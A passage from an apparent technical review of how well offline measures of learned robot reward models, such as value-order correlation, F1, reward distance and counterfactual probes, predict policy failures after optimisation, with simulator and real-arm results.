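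Liang and colleagues tested the limits of value-order correlation by collecting 1,117 videos of real robots and labelling when the robots made or lost progress. They scored 27 models and, as a control, a clock that does not use the video. The clock's value-order correlation was a perfect 1.000, higher than any model's. They also calculated F1 scores for detecting lost progress. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of setbacks that a model detects with the share of its detections that are correct. RoboReward 4B had one of the highest value-order correlations among the specialised models, 0.807, but the lowest F1 score in that group, 0.072. The highest F1 score for any model was 0.366.

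*Robometer* contains a similar warning. Adding preferences and failed attempts to its training data raised Kendall's tau from 0.31 to 0.64 on new robots and scenes, but value-order correlation rose only from 0.93 to 0.94.

The models did better at judging finished attempts. Liang and colleagues selected the 10% of videos with the highest final scores from Robometer or RoboReward, and the share of completed tasks was about twice that in a random selection. A reward can therefore be good enough to filter recordings but still be a poor signal to optimise at every step. Liang and colleagues argue that the harder a policy optimises a reward, the more accurate the reward needs to be. Luo and colleagues' results fit this argument, but the survey's own experiments only scored recordings and didn't test it by training policies.

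All of these studies concern learned reward models, most of which take camera images as input, so they apply to hand-chosen feature sets only by analogy. Camera images show which drawer moved, so nothing relevant is missing from Robometer's input. Its error more closely resembles that of a weighted sum that contains "a drawer opened" when the task needs "the named drawer opened". The survey has a closer parallel to a missing feature. When Liang and colleagues used camera views that hid the decisive part of the scene, nearly every model got worse at judging progress, and none had a way to signal that the view was inadequate.

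### Comparing the measures fault by fault

The next table shows this evidence alongside the results for the other measures. "Similar data" means recordings from the same situations as the training data.

| Measure | Missing feature | Spurious feature | Relevant quantity in the wrong form | Evidence that it predicts failure after optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, error or TAC on similar data | Yes, if people give opposite answers about identical features | No | Only if the data include values where the form fails | Mixed: a correlation of 0.83 on Robomimic, but Tien and colleagues' failing policies came from rewards with over 92% accuracy |
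| Accuracy on shifted pairs | Yes, if the shift separates the feature from its substitutes | Yes, if the shift breaks the correlation | Yes, if the shift reaches values where the form fails | Promising but thin: Hwang and colleagues' correlation of 0.924 |
| Reward distance on recorded transitions | Yes, unless another feature substitutes for it | Only if the transitions break the correlation | Only if the transitions include values where the form fails | Moderate in small random environments, where correlations with regret were 0.78 for DARD and up to 0.87 for STARC; weak on robot tasks |
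| Counterfactual probe | Yes, if someone thinks to edit the missing quantity | Yes, if someone suspects the feature | Yes, with edits at several values | Moderate: removing the fault that a probe found prevented wrong-object failures, but some rewards that fail a probe still train good policies |
| Situational confidence | Yes, unless another feature substitutes for it | No | Yes, if no weights fit the demonstrations | Little: user studies tested detection and learning from corrections |
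| Check on the starting policy's attempts | Yes, if the resulting bad outcome already occurs | Yes, if the resulting bad outcome already occurs | Yes, if the resulting bad outcome already occurs | The best advance predictions: seven of seven correct, but on two tasks |
| Policy regret | Yes, in the scenes tested | Yes, in the scenes tested | Yes, in the scenes tested | It measures the failure itself in those scenes |

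These ratings come from different tasks, robots and reward models. No study in the table tested all the measures on the same set of rewards with known faults, so small differences between rows shouldn't count for much.

The evidence is best for spurious features, because researchers can build a correlation into the training data, break it in the test and observe the policy. For missing features, the clearest result is from Tien and colleagues' feeding robot, where a large reward distance came before a very low success rate. There is least evidence about features that have the wrong form, and it comes mainly from the signed spoon position in the same study.

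### From simulators to working robots

Most of these failures happened in simulators, but Luo and colleagues ran trials on a real arm with the same controls. The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials, policies trained on task completion did so in 10.0%, and policies trained on Robometer's reward did so in 24.2%. The difference between the two trained groups was 14.2 percentage points, with an interval from about 4 to 25.

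They also scored videos of the starting policy on the real arm. Wrong-object failures had an average reward of 0.59, compared with 0.10 for all trials, so the check would have flagged the reward from real images too. These results and the *RoboReward* and *Robometer* trials, in which the policies improved on physical arms, show that faulty rewards can cause failures outside a simulator.

These were still laboratory trials, in which researchers chose the task and arranged the scene. A deployed robot encounters objects and people that researchers did not choose, and it repeats each task far more often. If a robot completes 20 trials without a failure, its true failure rate could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. A household robot that carries a mug five times a day makes 1,825 trips a year, so a 1% failure rate means about 18 failures a year.

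Robometer achieved an average F1 score of 0.81 when it classified 100 recordings of a real arm as successes or failures. That score measures how well it detects failures after they happen, but a test of a feature set must predict them before anyone trains the policy.

Logs from robots in use could help close this gap. Liang and colleagues cite a deployment study that describes naturally occurring failures on the SO-101, a small robot arm. Failure records provide the outcomes, but a test of prediction also needs offline scores for several different rewards from before deployment. Researchers would also have to watch about 770 trips by each robot to have an 80% chance of distinguishing one that fails on 1% of its trips from one that fails on 3%. If each robot carried mugs on five trips a day, this would take about five months.
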